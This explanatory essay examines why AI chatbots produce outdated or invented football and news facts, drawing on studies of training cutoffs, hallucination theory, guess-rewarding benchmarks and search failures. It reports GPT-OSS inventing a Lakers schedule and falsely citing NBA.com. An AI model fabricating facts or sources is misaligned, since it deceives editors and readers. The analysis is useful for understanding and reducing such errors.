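The figures are also approximate. Jiang and colleagues asked about each fact in four ways and counted it as "latest" if any of the four answers was up to date. That share should be at least as high as the average score on the same questions, but the average they report for GPT-4.1 is about 38%. The questions also used pictures, and a model may fail to recognise the player. The researchers dropped people and things that at least ten of the models couldn't identify, which reduces this problem without removing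 it. Even so, the stronger models clearly gave fewer irrelevant answers than the weaker ones, but a large share of their answers were outdated, and an outdated club is harder for an editor to notice than nonsense.

Developers have since released better models with later cutoffs. Anthropic's specification pages, *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*, give the dates for successive versions of one model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the cutoff for a competitor, and AWS's page of the same title gives the date Amazon's cloud service began to offer it.

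| Model | Stated cutoff | Available from | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 9, 2026 | More than four months |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | September 8, 2026 (on Amazon's service) | More than four months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 1, 2026 | Two to three months |

Google is less specific about Gemini's training cutoff. Stuff's *Here’s the real reason your AI chatbot keeps getting things wrong*, an undated consumer article, reports that Gemini has no strict cutoff and that its core training data extend to early 2026.

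These intervals are shorter than those of a few years ago, but they fall at a bad time for football. The main European leagues do most of their transfer business between June and the start of September. GPT-6 Astra's training data end before the summer of 2026, so they can include only moves that clubs had announced early. Claude Fable 5.1's training data can include at most the first weeks of summer transfers. Both models were therefore missing most of a transfer window when they were released. Anthropic warns users in *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* that its models may lack information about events after their cutoffs.

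A model also keeps the same knowledge cutoff for as long as people use it. Anthropic already lists Claude Fable 5 as a legacy model but will not retire it before June 2027. A publisher that generated match previews with it and never switched models would by then be relying on knowledge about 17 months old.

Developers cannot easily correct a model after each transfer. When Dhingra and colleagues updated their T5 models only on news from 2019, the models forgot older facts. Mixing old and new articles reduced the damage, particularly in the version with dates. Jiang and colleagues tried knowledge editing, in which software changes a single fact in a trained model. With one method, an old open model called LLaVA-v1.5 answered 98% of questions about current facts correctly when the researchers undid each edit before making the next, but only 31% when they let the edits accumulate. With another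 method, accuracy fell less, from 66% to 54%. The results for accumulated edits are the relevant ones here because a transfer window involves hundreds of changes.

### How quickly a remembered squad goes out of date

A simple calculation shows how much a gap of this size matters. Suppose a model has learned a squad of 25 names perfectly, and each player leaves at a constant rate of 0.3 a year, independently of the others. The probability that a given player is still there after t years is e^(−0.3t). After one year that is 0.74, so about 18.5 of the 25 names are still right. For all 25 to be right, every player must have stayed, which has a probability of

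(e^(−0.3))²⁵ = e^(−7.5) ≈ 0.00055

or about 1 in 1,800. After 18 months, the exponent becomes −11.25 and the chance falls to about 1 in 77,000. Since most stories don't list a whole squad, the last column of the table gives the chance that four named players are all still at the club.

| Age of the memory | Names still right, out of 25 | Chance that all 25 are right | Chance that four named players are all right |
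|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 21.5 | 1 in 43 | 55% |
| 1 year | 18.5 | 1 in 1,800 | 30% |
| 18 months | 15.9 | 1 in 77,000 | 17% |

The turnover rate of 0.3 is assumed, not measured. At that rate, players stay an average of three years and four months, which fits a remark by Dhingra and colleagues that the city an athlete plays in changes every few years. Some clubs will have a much higher rate, especially those that depend on loans and one-year contracts.

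Players don't leave independently of each other either. A relegated club may sell half its team, while a successful one keeps nearly everybody. If half of all clubs keep 90% of their players over a year and the other half keep 58%, the average is still 18.5 correct names out of 25. But the chance of a perfect list for a club picked at random rises from 1 in 1,800 to about 1 in 28, almost entirely because of the stable clubs. The average is therefore much more dependable than the probabilities in the third column.

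Departures also cluster in time. A squad list from the end of April will probably lose few names in May, but a large share of the year's departures will probably follow by early September. The first row is likely to be too optimistic when a model's information is only six months old but a summer window has passed since, and it is too pessimistic when only the spring has passed.

The calculation leaves out new arrivals. If the club replaced everyone who left, a list with 18.5 correct names would also be missing about 6.5 current players, and a preview based on it could overlook an important new striker. The calculation also assumes that the model's memory was correct on the day the count begins, which should be the effective cutoff for that club. If a model's stated cutoff was six months ago but its memory of a small club matches text from a year earlier, the 18-month row applies.

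Whether a model names the wrong manager depends on one person having left, but almost every story about a team mentions its manager. Outdated information in the model may be why She Kicks named Gareth Taylor.

### Why today's date helps only partly

Software often includes the current date in a model's instructions. This helps because a model without the date may treat the end of its training data as the present. However, the date doesn't give the model any information about transfers after training. It can only help the model choose among the clubs it learned about in training, and perhaps make it more cautious.

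In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tested which year's facts models give when an answer has changed over time. They used Wikipedia tables to write 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2 has a cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019. When the researchers added "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question, along with five sample questions and answers from that year, the largest version's score against the facts of 2022 rose from 17.2 to 27.4. The score measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

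Changing the instructions alone produced that large improvement, which shows that the model had some recent facts in memory that it wasn't using. But when the researchers accepted the correct answer for any year since 2000, the model scored 54.1 with the same instructions. So even with the year named and examples supplied, a large share of its answers were correct for some other year. The examples also contributed to the improvement, so a newsroom that adds only today's date would probably see a smaller gain.

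The researchers also trained the model further on questions with answers from 2022, without stating the year in the questions. This raised the score to 27.9, hardly more than the instructions did. When they trained it to give answers from other years, it did best for 2019 rather than 2022. They suspect that the training data contained too little text about the latest facts. The gains were larger for topics with more widely read Wikipedia pages. If the same holds for football, adding the date would help least with the small clubs that models recall least accurately.

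Wallat and colleagues found other signs that models made limited use of dates. In questions based on New York Times articles, replacing the correct year with one three years off lowered Alpaca's score by only about 10%, though a player can change clubs twice in that time. Replacing the year with a phrase such as "four years ago" lowered scores by 23% to 35% in the two models they tested, even though both could work out the right year when asked to do only that. Scores were higher when the question left out the time than when it used such a phrase. An instruction to name "the squad for the 2026–27 season" is therefore probably safer than one that refers to "this season" or "last year's team".

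Jiang and colleagues found a much bigger gap between questions with and without a date, but it isn't a fair measure of how much naming a date helps. GPT-4.1 scored 81% when a question gave a specific date, such as January 1, 2024, and 38% when it used the word "currently". The researchers chose the dates at random from the periods in their records, so many of the dated questions concerned older facts that the training data covered well. The questions about the present included changes too recent for the training data, which the model couldn't have known about however the questions were worded.

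The date could also make a model less sure of facts that tend to change. Dhingra and colleagues tested this by asking about later and later years. The T5 version trained with dates lost confidence more quickly in facts that had changed before than in stable ones. In a small set of 86 questions about future events, a version without the extra news training remained about equally confident however far in the future the event was. A model like that would name last season's goalkeeper for next year's match with no less confidence than for a past one.

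Current models do recognise dates that are obviously out of range. GPT-4.1 correctly declined 91% of Jiang and colleagues' questions about future dates, including one about a footballer's club in 2075. A request for a preview of Saturday's match is much harder to recognise as a problem, because the date is ordinary, the club is familiar, and the model can supply a goalkeeper's name that was right a few months ago.

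## Why models invent details instead of leaving a gap

A model with outdated training data can still name last season's goalkeeper, but it has no information for much of what goes into a match report. Suppose an editor gives a model only the score of last night's match, Eastmere 2, Norhaven 1, and asks for 300 words. The model may well invent scorers, goal times and quotations, which appear in neither its training data nor the editor's request.

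Match reports nearly always contain these details, so a model trained on them learns to put them in. After the words "Eastmere took the lead in the", published reports usually give a minute. A model might assign a probability of 0.95 to all the possible minutes together, but only 0.03 to the most likely one. It will then almost certainly write a minute, which will almost certainly be wrong. Saying that Eastmere scored "at a time that nobody noted" would be more honest, but such wording is rare in the training text because people who write match reports have usually seen the match. If the model picks "23rd", it builds the later text on that choice, and may write that Norhaven equalised "ten minutes later".

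Models can invent quotations in the same way. Winning managers tend to praise their players' character, so a model can produce a likely remark for any winning manager.

### Facts that appear only once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in autumn.

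One explanation starts with pretraining, when a model learns to predict existing text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout that text. But no pattern connects a person's name with their birthday, so if the training text lacks the date, a model can't distinguish the true one from the 364 false ones.

To make this precise, the researchers compare writing with sorting. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors, and a program that has to label each one. Any language model can do this job: it labels a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The researchers prove that

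writing error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays. The last term, δ, compares how much probability the model and the training text give to the statements that the model labels valid. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could fit the training text better by rescaling its probabilities. A model that can't sort true birthdays from false ones will therefore also write false ones. One that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large because it would hardly resemble the training text.

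For facts without any pattern, Kalai and colleagues also give a bound that depends on how many facts appear only once. Let sr be the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, m the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If 20% of the examples are birthdays that appear only once, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. With a million examples, it drops to about 8%. The often-quoted rule that 20% one-off facts means 20% hallucinations therefore holds only for very large collections.

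Facts that appear only once matter because they indicate how many others are missing, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If one in five mentions of a player in a large pile of match reports is that player's only mention, about one in five mentions in the next report will be of somebody who isn't in the pile.

Little is written about most players outside the top divisions. A star's first club appears in thousands of texts, while the first club of Marta Solberg, the imaginary Eastmere defender, may appear in one line of a local paper or nowhere. A model asked for her profile has still learned from other players' profiles to include a first club, a debut and a contract length, and it can produce a likely value for each.

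The theorem doesn't fit football exactly, since it assumes that each correct answer is drawn at random from the possible ones. A player's Norwegian surname, for example, makes a Norwegian youth club more likely. Such patterns improve a model's guesses, but they also make its wrong guesses harder to notice. The bound is also weaker for questions with few possible answers. If the answer must be one of 25 players in a squad, there are 24 wrong answers, so m is 24 and the term 2/m alone lowers the bound by about eight percentage points.

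### Tests that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare models work against this goal. They examined ten widely used tests, including some on science, mathematics and programming, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give that reply fewer points than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

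Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. If a model's answer has a probability c of being right, its expected score is

c − (1 − c) × L

Abstaining scores 0, so answering raises the expected score only if c > (1 − c) × L, where c is the model's confidence in its answer and L is the penalty for a wrong one. This is the same as c > L/(1 + L). For answering to raise the expected score only above a chosen confidence t, the penalty must be L = t/(1 − t).

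For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% confident about who scored Eastmere's winner would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by naming her, so it should leave the name out and score 0. Without a penalty, the same guess would average 0.6 points, and even a guess with a 1% chance of being right would score better on average than abstaining.

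| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | 0 |

The penalty for wrong answers can change which model ranks higher on a test. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone. If a correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost three, GPT-5-mini would rank higher, with −46 points per 100 questions against −210 for o4-mini.

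How often GPT-5-mini abstained depended heavily on its instructions. When the researchers added to each question that only correct answers would earn credit, it abstained on just 1.5% of questions. It then got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini, but its share of wrong answers rose to 76.7%. An editor who insists on a complete report with scorers and minutes may unintentionally have a similar effect, although the experiment didn't test match reports.

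The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce errors on four leading models of the time. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. All four gave fewer wrong answers, but their accuracy also fell. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy dropped from 71% to 61%, while its score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but it doesn't measure how much of today's guessing results from it.

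Stating the scoring rule in the question helped only partly. The models abstained more often when the penalty for wrong answers was higher. But at settings equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the double-answer method, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question. Too many of the answers they gave were wrong, which suggests that telling a model to "write only what you are sure of" would not make its copy safe.

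### Objections to the theory

This theory grew from an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. In that framework, *Innovation* (2026) explains, a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training documents can contain, whether or not it is true. "Petra Lind plays for Eastmere" would still count as a fact after her transfer, because old match reports contain it. The newer theory separates valid statements from errors directly, but it assumes that the training text has no errors. That assumption fails for sports text whenever a player changes teams. The theory therefore explains invented facts better than outdated ones, and the balance of old and new text is a more useful explanation for the outdated ones.

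Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that every system must invent things. The proof described in the first section seems to support that claim, which might make changing the tests look pointless. Their counterexample is a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, though it couldn't write a match report.

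OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the research, says that even better models won't be able to answer every question, however large they are and however well they search, because some questions have no available answer. One example is what a manager told the players behind a closed door at half-time. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, because a test without penalties for wrong answers still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

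References to books and articles are harder for the theory to explain. They usually appear in several places, such as an author's website and other people's bibliographies, so few of them should be one-off facts, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues point out that their bound is only a minimum, and suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does. The theorem still holds, but its practical use is limited because a model can get a fact wrong even when it appears in many texts.

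A match report also differs from a quiz question because it contains dozens of claims, and the theory counts the whole text as an error if one of them is false. Suppose a report includes six details that each have a 60% chance of being right, independently of one another. The chance that all six are right is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. With a threshold of 75%, the model should leave out all six. The report would be very short but true, and it wouldn't need the words "I don't know". The researchers acknowledge that their three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" don't capture well how a model can deal with uncertainty by leaving out details or hedging.

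### How often leading models abstain

Some tests now do penalise wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from October 2026, takes off a point for each wrong answer and none for a refusal. The net score runs from −100 to 100. The testers also report a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model didn't answer correctly:

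hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model, 68%, and a net score of 46. It reports that Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. The other figures in this table are approximations calculated from these.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
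| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Partly right or not attempted | 10% | 37% |
| Score with no penalty | 68 | 59 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 46 | 54 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 2 | 45 |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Carbon, but when it lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one about two times in three, compared with about one time in nine for Carbon. A newspaper that prints corrections would probably prefer Carbon's behaviour for unsupported details, even though it would leave more gaps for a reporter to fill.

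Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. A low rate can mislead on its own, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. The questions cover fields such as business, health, law and software, but not sport, so these figures aren't error rates for squads or match reports. They do show that leading models differ greatly in how often they guess, and that the most accurate model isn't the most cautious.

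### An invented basketball schedule

Models can also make things up after looking for the facts and failing to find them. Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026), in *ToolTurns*, tested nine models on conversations in which they had to fetch data to answer a simulated user. In one conversation, the user asked when a "big game" was coming up and, if the model asked for clarification, explained that this meant the Los Angeles Lakers in October. Depending on the request, the basketball data service returned an error, games from past seasons or another team's games.

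OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS asked which sport the user meant, then made six data requests and eight web searches. The search results named the Warriors, the Suns and the Jazz as the Lakers' October opponents but gave no dates. GPT-OSS then listed three dates that appeared in nothing it had retrieved, presented them as the Lakers' only home games that month and cited the official schedule on NBA.com as its source.

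GPT-OSS called October 25, 2026 a Saturday, but it was a Sunday. It also gave the wrong weekdays for the other two games, and all three weekdays match the 2025 calendar. Checking the dates against a calendar would have raised doubts, but an editor who checked only the opponents would have found support for them in the search results.

The rest of the conversation was based on the date GPT-OSS had made up. The simulated user asked when the October 25 game would start, and the model reported one of three conflicting times it found online. By the end, the user was asking about vegetarian food at a fan event for the game.

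Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found a news item that put the season opener against the Warriors on October 5. It gave that date and added that it couldn't confirm the tip-off time. A language model judge marked the answer as a failure because the user had asked for the exact date and time. GPT-OSS's invented schedule received the same mark. Gholami and colleagues acknowledge that their strict criterion scores an honest partial answer no higher than a wrong one. Under that rule, making up a tip-off time couldn't have lowered Opus's score, and would have raised it by a point if the judge had accepted the answer.

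Google's Gemma 4 gave an outdated answer that did better than the honest one. It named a game against Boston on October 31, 2024, although GPT-OSS and Opus both searched for games in October 2026. The answer passed because its date matched a search result. The judge compared answers with the retrieved data, which were stored or simulated rather than live, and not with the real schedule. Opus's date could therefore also be false, even though Opus reported its source faithfully.

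Elsewhere in the test, the judge did accept an answer that disclosed a problem. When a phone database failed, Opus told the user that the records were unreliable and described Samsung's Galaxy S23 from memory. It passed all three requests in that conversation, while GPT-5.4-mini, which gave up, failed all three. Memory is a reasonable fallback for a phone released in 2023, but relying on it for a football squad would mean listing players who have left.

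Across the whole test, GPT-OSS formally gave up in 12.4% of its final responses, more than any other model, and Opus in 0.1%. Yet GPT-OSS invented the schedule, while Opus admitted the gap. A model's overall rate of giving up therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will give up when facts are missing. The rate also seems to exclude answers like Opus's, which leave out one detail and provide the rest.

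### A refusal that nobody read

A model's refusal to write helps a publisher only if a person or software notices it. El-Balad, for example, published as news what appears to be a refusal to write about Ricardo Pepi. Bassyonni's opening lines, which mention "the verified facts in this prompt", also serve as the page's summary for search engines and social networks. The site split the headline into keywords, so "impossible" and "missing" became search terms for the story. The page's code marks it for indexing by search engines, and the recorded times of publication and last change are identical to the second, which suggests that nobody had corrected it by then.

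After the refusal, the text describes Alejandro Zendejas's route from Ciudad Juárez through El Paso, FC Dallas and Necaxa to the United States squad. An editor could have made the story usable by writing a new headline and deleting a sentence. The publishing software evidently accepted any text in the headline field.

A publisher could also prevent such pages by instructing the model never to refuse. In terms of the scoring rule, that would penalize abstention but not a false sentence about Pepi, unless a reader noticed and complained.

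## Why web search and supplied documents leave errors in

A model without current information may name a former manager or make one up. Giving it current pages to work from helps a great deal, but the software can still make errors at several steps between receiving a question and producing an answer.

Suppose Eastmere, an imaginary club, dismissed Ruth Tanner in October 2026 after six years as manager and appointed Birgit Holm. If someone asks in December who manages Eastmere, a model whose training data ended that spring was trained on plenty of text about Tanner and nothing about Holm's appointment.

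| Stage | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to search | The software runs a search, because managers change | It answers "Tanner" from memory |
| Wording the query | "Eastmere manager December 2026" | "Eastmere manager 2025", because the training data make 2025 look recent |
| Choosing pages | The search returns a report of Holm's appointment | An old profile of Tanner ranks higher, or the page is about the men's team |
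| Reading dates | The model works out when each page's claim was true | It takes an old interview for a new one because the site has changed the date |
| Settling conflicts | The model prefers the recent report to its memory | It names Tanner with the report about Holm in front of it |
| Writing | The text contains only what the pages support | It adds that Holm "has already won over the dressing room" |

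If each of the six stages worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, and any failure made the answer wrong, the answer would be right about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). The real figure for a question like this should be higher, because a model can search again after a poor result, and even a model that never searches will be right about every club that has kept its manager.

### Deciding whether to search

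On January 3, 2026, United States forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and denied that there had been an invasion or a capture. The version Wired used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, and Wired called such answers "expected behavior" for models with a cutoff.

*AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) offers a different explanation, that chatbots do not always search when they can. On January 5, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism put the same question to ChatGPT, which this time searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers concluded that the difference was whether ChatGPT had searched.

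Chatbots don't search the web for every question, because searching uses computing resources and delays the answer. Routing software triggers a search based on the question and its context. Chatbot companies don't disclose how this works, and it probably changes often. A reporter who asks the same question twice in a week can therefore get a current answer one time and an outdated one the other.

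Perplexity, a chatbot whose maker says it draws on the web in real time, also got the Maduro question wrong. A spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, that led it to use less computing power on the answer, which may then have relied on old data. The reply was correct that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025", but it also suggested that reports of his capture probably came from misinformation. An editor who trusted it might have held back a true story.

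Wired advised users to remember that chatbots' information may be out of date. The Tow Center researchers object that this makes users responsible for a decision they can't see, which is whether the chatbot searches the web. They argue that if a company advertises live search, failing to search on a plain question about current events is a product defect. The Tow Center has the better argument about responsibility, but the two explanations of the error are compatible. ChatGPT's routing led it to answer without searching, and its training cutoff determined what the wrong answer contained.

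Its evidence is thin, though, because it repeated a single question and inferred the routing decision from the answer. OpenAI could have adjusted the routing in the meantime, or two days of heavy news coverage could have made a search more likely. Either change would matter to a sports desk. Routing software might learn to recognise an event as unusual as the capture of a president, but the question "Who manages Eastmere?" contains no sign that the answer has changed since spring.

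### Where answers go wrong after a search

Hu, Singh and colleagues traced errors through the later stages in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (October 2026). They took 144 English questions from three existing tests, all about fast-changing facts in fields such as sport, finance and politics. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best, answering 48.6% correctly from memory and 70.1% with web search. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 34.0% to 64.6%.

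Search clearly helped, but GPT-5.4 still got three in ten of these hard questions wrong. It scored 55% on one of the three tests, which used questions reworked until leading models consistently failed them. It scored 86% on the easiest test, and even those questions required combining several facts, so naming a club's manager should be easier still.

The choice of search engine made a large difference. Replacing OpenAI's own search with outside services lowered GPT-5.4's score to 41.0% with Tavily and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo, both below its score with no search. The same services raised the score of Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, from 16.7% to 40.3% and 31.9% respectively. One possible reason is that GPT-5.4 already had many of the answers in memory, so poor search results could replace a right answer with a wrong one, while Qwen had fewer right answers to lose. A newsroom that connects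 a good model to a cheap search service may therefore get less accurate answers than the developer's own chatbot would give.

To find out where each wrong answer came from, the researchers ran a series of checks:

1. Look for the necessary information in the search results. If it is missing, a second model reads the queries and decides whether the wording or the search engine was at fault.
2. Give the original model only the pages with the right information. If it still fails, it has misinterpreted them.
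3. If it succeeds, add the other pages from its search. If it now fails, those pages have distracted it.

The query can fail if it contains the wrong year, and the search can fail if outdated pages rank above fresh ones. An old profile of Tanner may have collected six years of links from other sites, which search engines tend to reward. But problems after retrieval were more common. They occurred in 88.9% of the GPT-5.4 failures the researchers reviewed and 100% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro failures, while problems with the query or the search occurred in 27.8% and 23.1%, respectively. Each model's figures add up to more than 100% because the second and third checks were run even when the search had failed, so one wrong answer could have two causes.

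This also means that "after retrieval" includes some answers the model gave without having received the right page. When the researchers later supplied the page, the model got the question wrong again. Better reasoning alone wouldn't have corrected the original answers. The samples are also small, as the percentages and significance tests are consistent with just 18 reviewed failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini. The direction of the result is convincing, but the exact shares could easily differ with another set of questions.

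The researchers also had to discard some apparent failures because the answer key was wrong. In 76% of the key's errors, the answer had gone out of date. A newsroom that keeps its own list of verified facts will have the same problem unless it dates each entry.

### Misleading dates and near misses

Live search results change constantly, so Hu and colleagues ran a second experiment with fixed sets of pages. Each set contained the right information along with pages that supported a wrong answer. Some of the latter were outdated, and others were correct but answered a slightly different question, as a page about Eastmere's men's team would. The researchers also put new dates on old pages and had a model write false versions of correct ones. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5.4.

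| Pages alongside the right ones | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% |
| Outdated pages and near misses | 55.6% |
| The same, plus redated and false pages, with web addresses visible | 43.1% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

The number and length of the misleading pages stayed roughly the same throughout, so the differences in results came from the type of page. Outdated pages alone did little damage, probably because a model can handle them by relying on the newest page. That rule fails when the newest page is about the men's team, or when a publisher has put today's date on last year's squad list.

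To test how much the models relied on such labels, the researchers swapped them between right and wrong pages without changing the text. Swapping the dates lowered accuracy by 7.3 percentage points, and swapping the websites' names lowered it by 23.6 points. A model that relies on a site's name can be misled by a site like She Kicks, which kept its respected name after a change of owner.

The fake sites in the experiment had names such as totally-real-news.info, so a real site with a good reputation might mislead models more than these did. But most searches for a club's manager will not return a deliberately falsified page, so the second and third rows of the table are closer to ordinary sports research.

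Telling a model to be careful had mixed results. In one version, GPT-5.4-mini first filtered the pages for relevance and reliability, then answered from the rest. Filtering raised its score from 43.1% to 57.6% with redated and false pages and visible page addresses. With only outdated pages and near misses, filtering lowered the score slightly, from 55.6% to 52.8%, perhaps because it removed pages the model needed.

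Near misses are common in sports statistics. Quadrelli (2025), in *AI is making sports fans (and hockey writing) lazy and stupid*, asked ChatGPT where Logan Cooley, an ice hockey forward, had finished in the National Hockey League's scoring in 2023–24. Cooley was tied for 167th. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't find a ranking, then estimated between 120th and 200th, and finally answered 183rd. The page it had used showed "183" next to Cooley's name, but the page's totals included the playoffs, and the usual ranking covers only the regular season. An editor who followed the link might well have approved the answer.

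### How often assistants get the news wrong

The largest test of chatbots on news questions is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries questioned the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini, and their journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers. The main figures come from 2,709 answers to 30 questions that all the broadcasters asked, such as "Who is the Pope?"

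The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. They found serious sourcing problems in 31%, such as a missing source or a link to a page that didn't support the claim, and major accuracy issues in 20%. An answer could have both. The 20% figure is more relevant to wrong names and scores, since an answer with a useless link can still be true.

Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure, with serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other three assistants. Without Gemini, the share of answers with any significant issue would be about 34% instead of 45%. All four had similar rates of accuracy problems, at 18% to 22%.

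The study tested consumer assistants, and no editor checked their answers before the journalists graded them. It suggests what a reporter might have copied from a chatbot in mid-2025 without checking, but it doesn't measure errors in published news. The assistants were told to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which may have led them to weaker sources than they would otherwise have chosen. The graders worked for broadcasters that are pressing regulators to act against AI companies, though many of the mistakes they list are beyond dispute.

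Of the answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, 47% had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, noticed that assistants often combined articles from different times into one misleading account. A club's injury list in the week before a match presents the same difficulty, because each day's report contradicts the one before.

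The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC test. Among answers the BBC evaluated, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later, and the share with a significant accuracy issue fell from 31% to 25%. The second round used free versions, while the first included some paid ones, so the comparison may understate the progress. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so the 2025 percentages aren't a reliable guide to today's error rates.

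A newer round of the EBU study would help, but none seems to have appeared in 2026. The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), mentions plans to look for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published in July, still uses the October 2025 figures.

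Other organisations ran their own tests in 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections. That is higher than the European figure for major accuracy issues, but the tests used different questions and standards, and a small slip might count in one and not in the other.

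*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, which rates news sites. They asked chatbots about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. But when Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake images and false claims, they repeated misinformation both before and after the charity had published corrections.

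State propaganda is probably an easier subject than a change of manager, because many organisations write articles specifically to refute propaganda. Nobody writes an article to refute the outdated claim that Ruth Tanner manages Eastmere.

### When a page contradicts the model's memory

Pope Francis died in April 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him in May. Later that month, ChatGPT answered one of Yle's questions by naming Francis as the current pope. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), the source that ChatGPT cited had the correct information. When the Dutch broadcasters asked Copilot, it named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death.

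A likely explanation is that the model's memory outweighed the page. Twelve years of text in the training data connect "Pope" with "Francis". A calculation with odds shows how the balance might work:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (chance of seeing this page if Tanner is manager ÷ chance of seeing it if Holm is)

Suppose a model's memory favours Tanner over Holm as the manager by 20 to 1, and a page naming Holm is ten times as likely to exist if Holm is the manager. Reading that page cuts the odds to 20 × 1/10 = 2, so the model still favours Tanner by 2 to 1. A second, independent page would cut them to 0.2, or 5 to 1 in favour of Holm. A second page copied from the first should not change the odds, but software may well count it as new evidence.

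Language models don't carry out this calculation explicitly, and the numbers are made up. A well-designed system would also start with much lower odds for Tanner, since many managers lose their jobs within a year. But the example shows why one correct page may not be enough, particularly for someone who held a post for a long time.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and rely too much on a page. In the European study, Copilot told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It accurately cited a CBC story from 2023, but Sweden joined in 2024 and brought the total to 32. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot said that a vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", based on a BBC article from 2006. Newer pages would have prevented both errors, but they might not have prevented the one about the pope.

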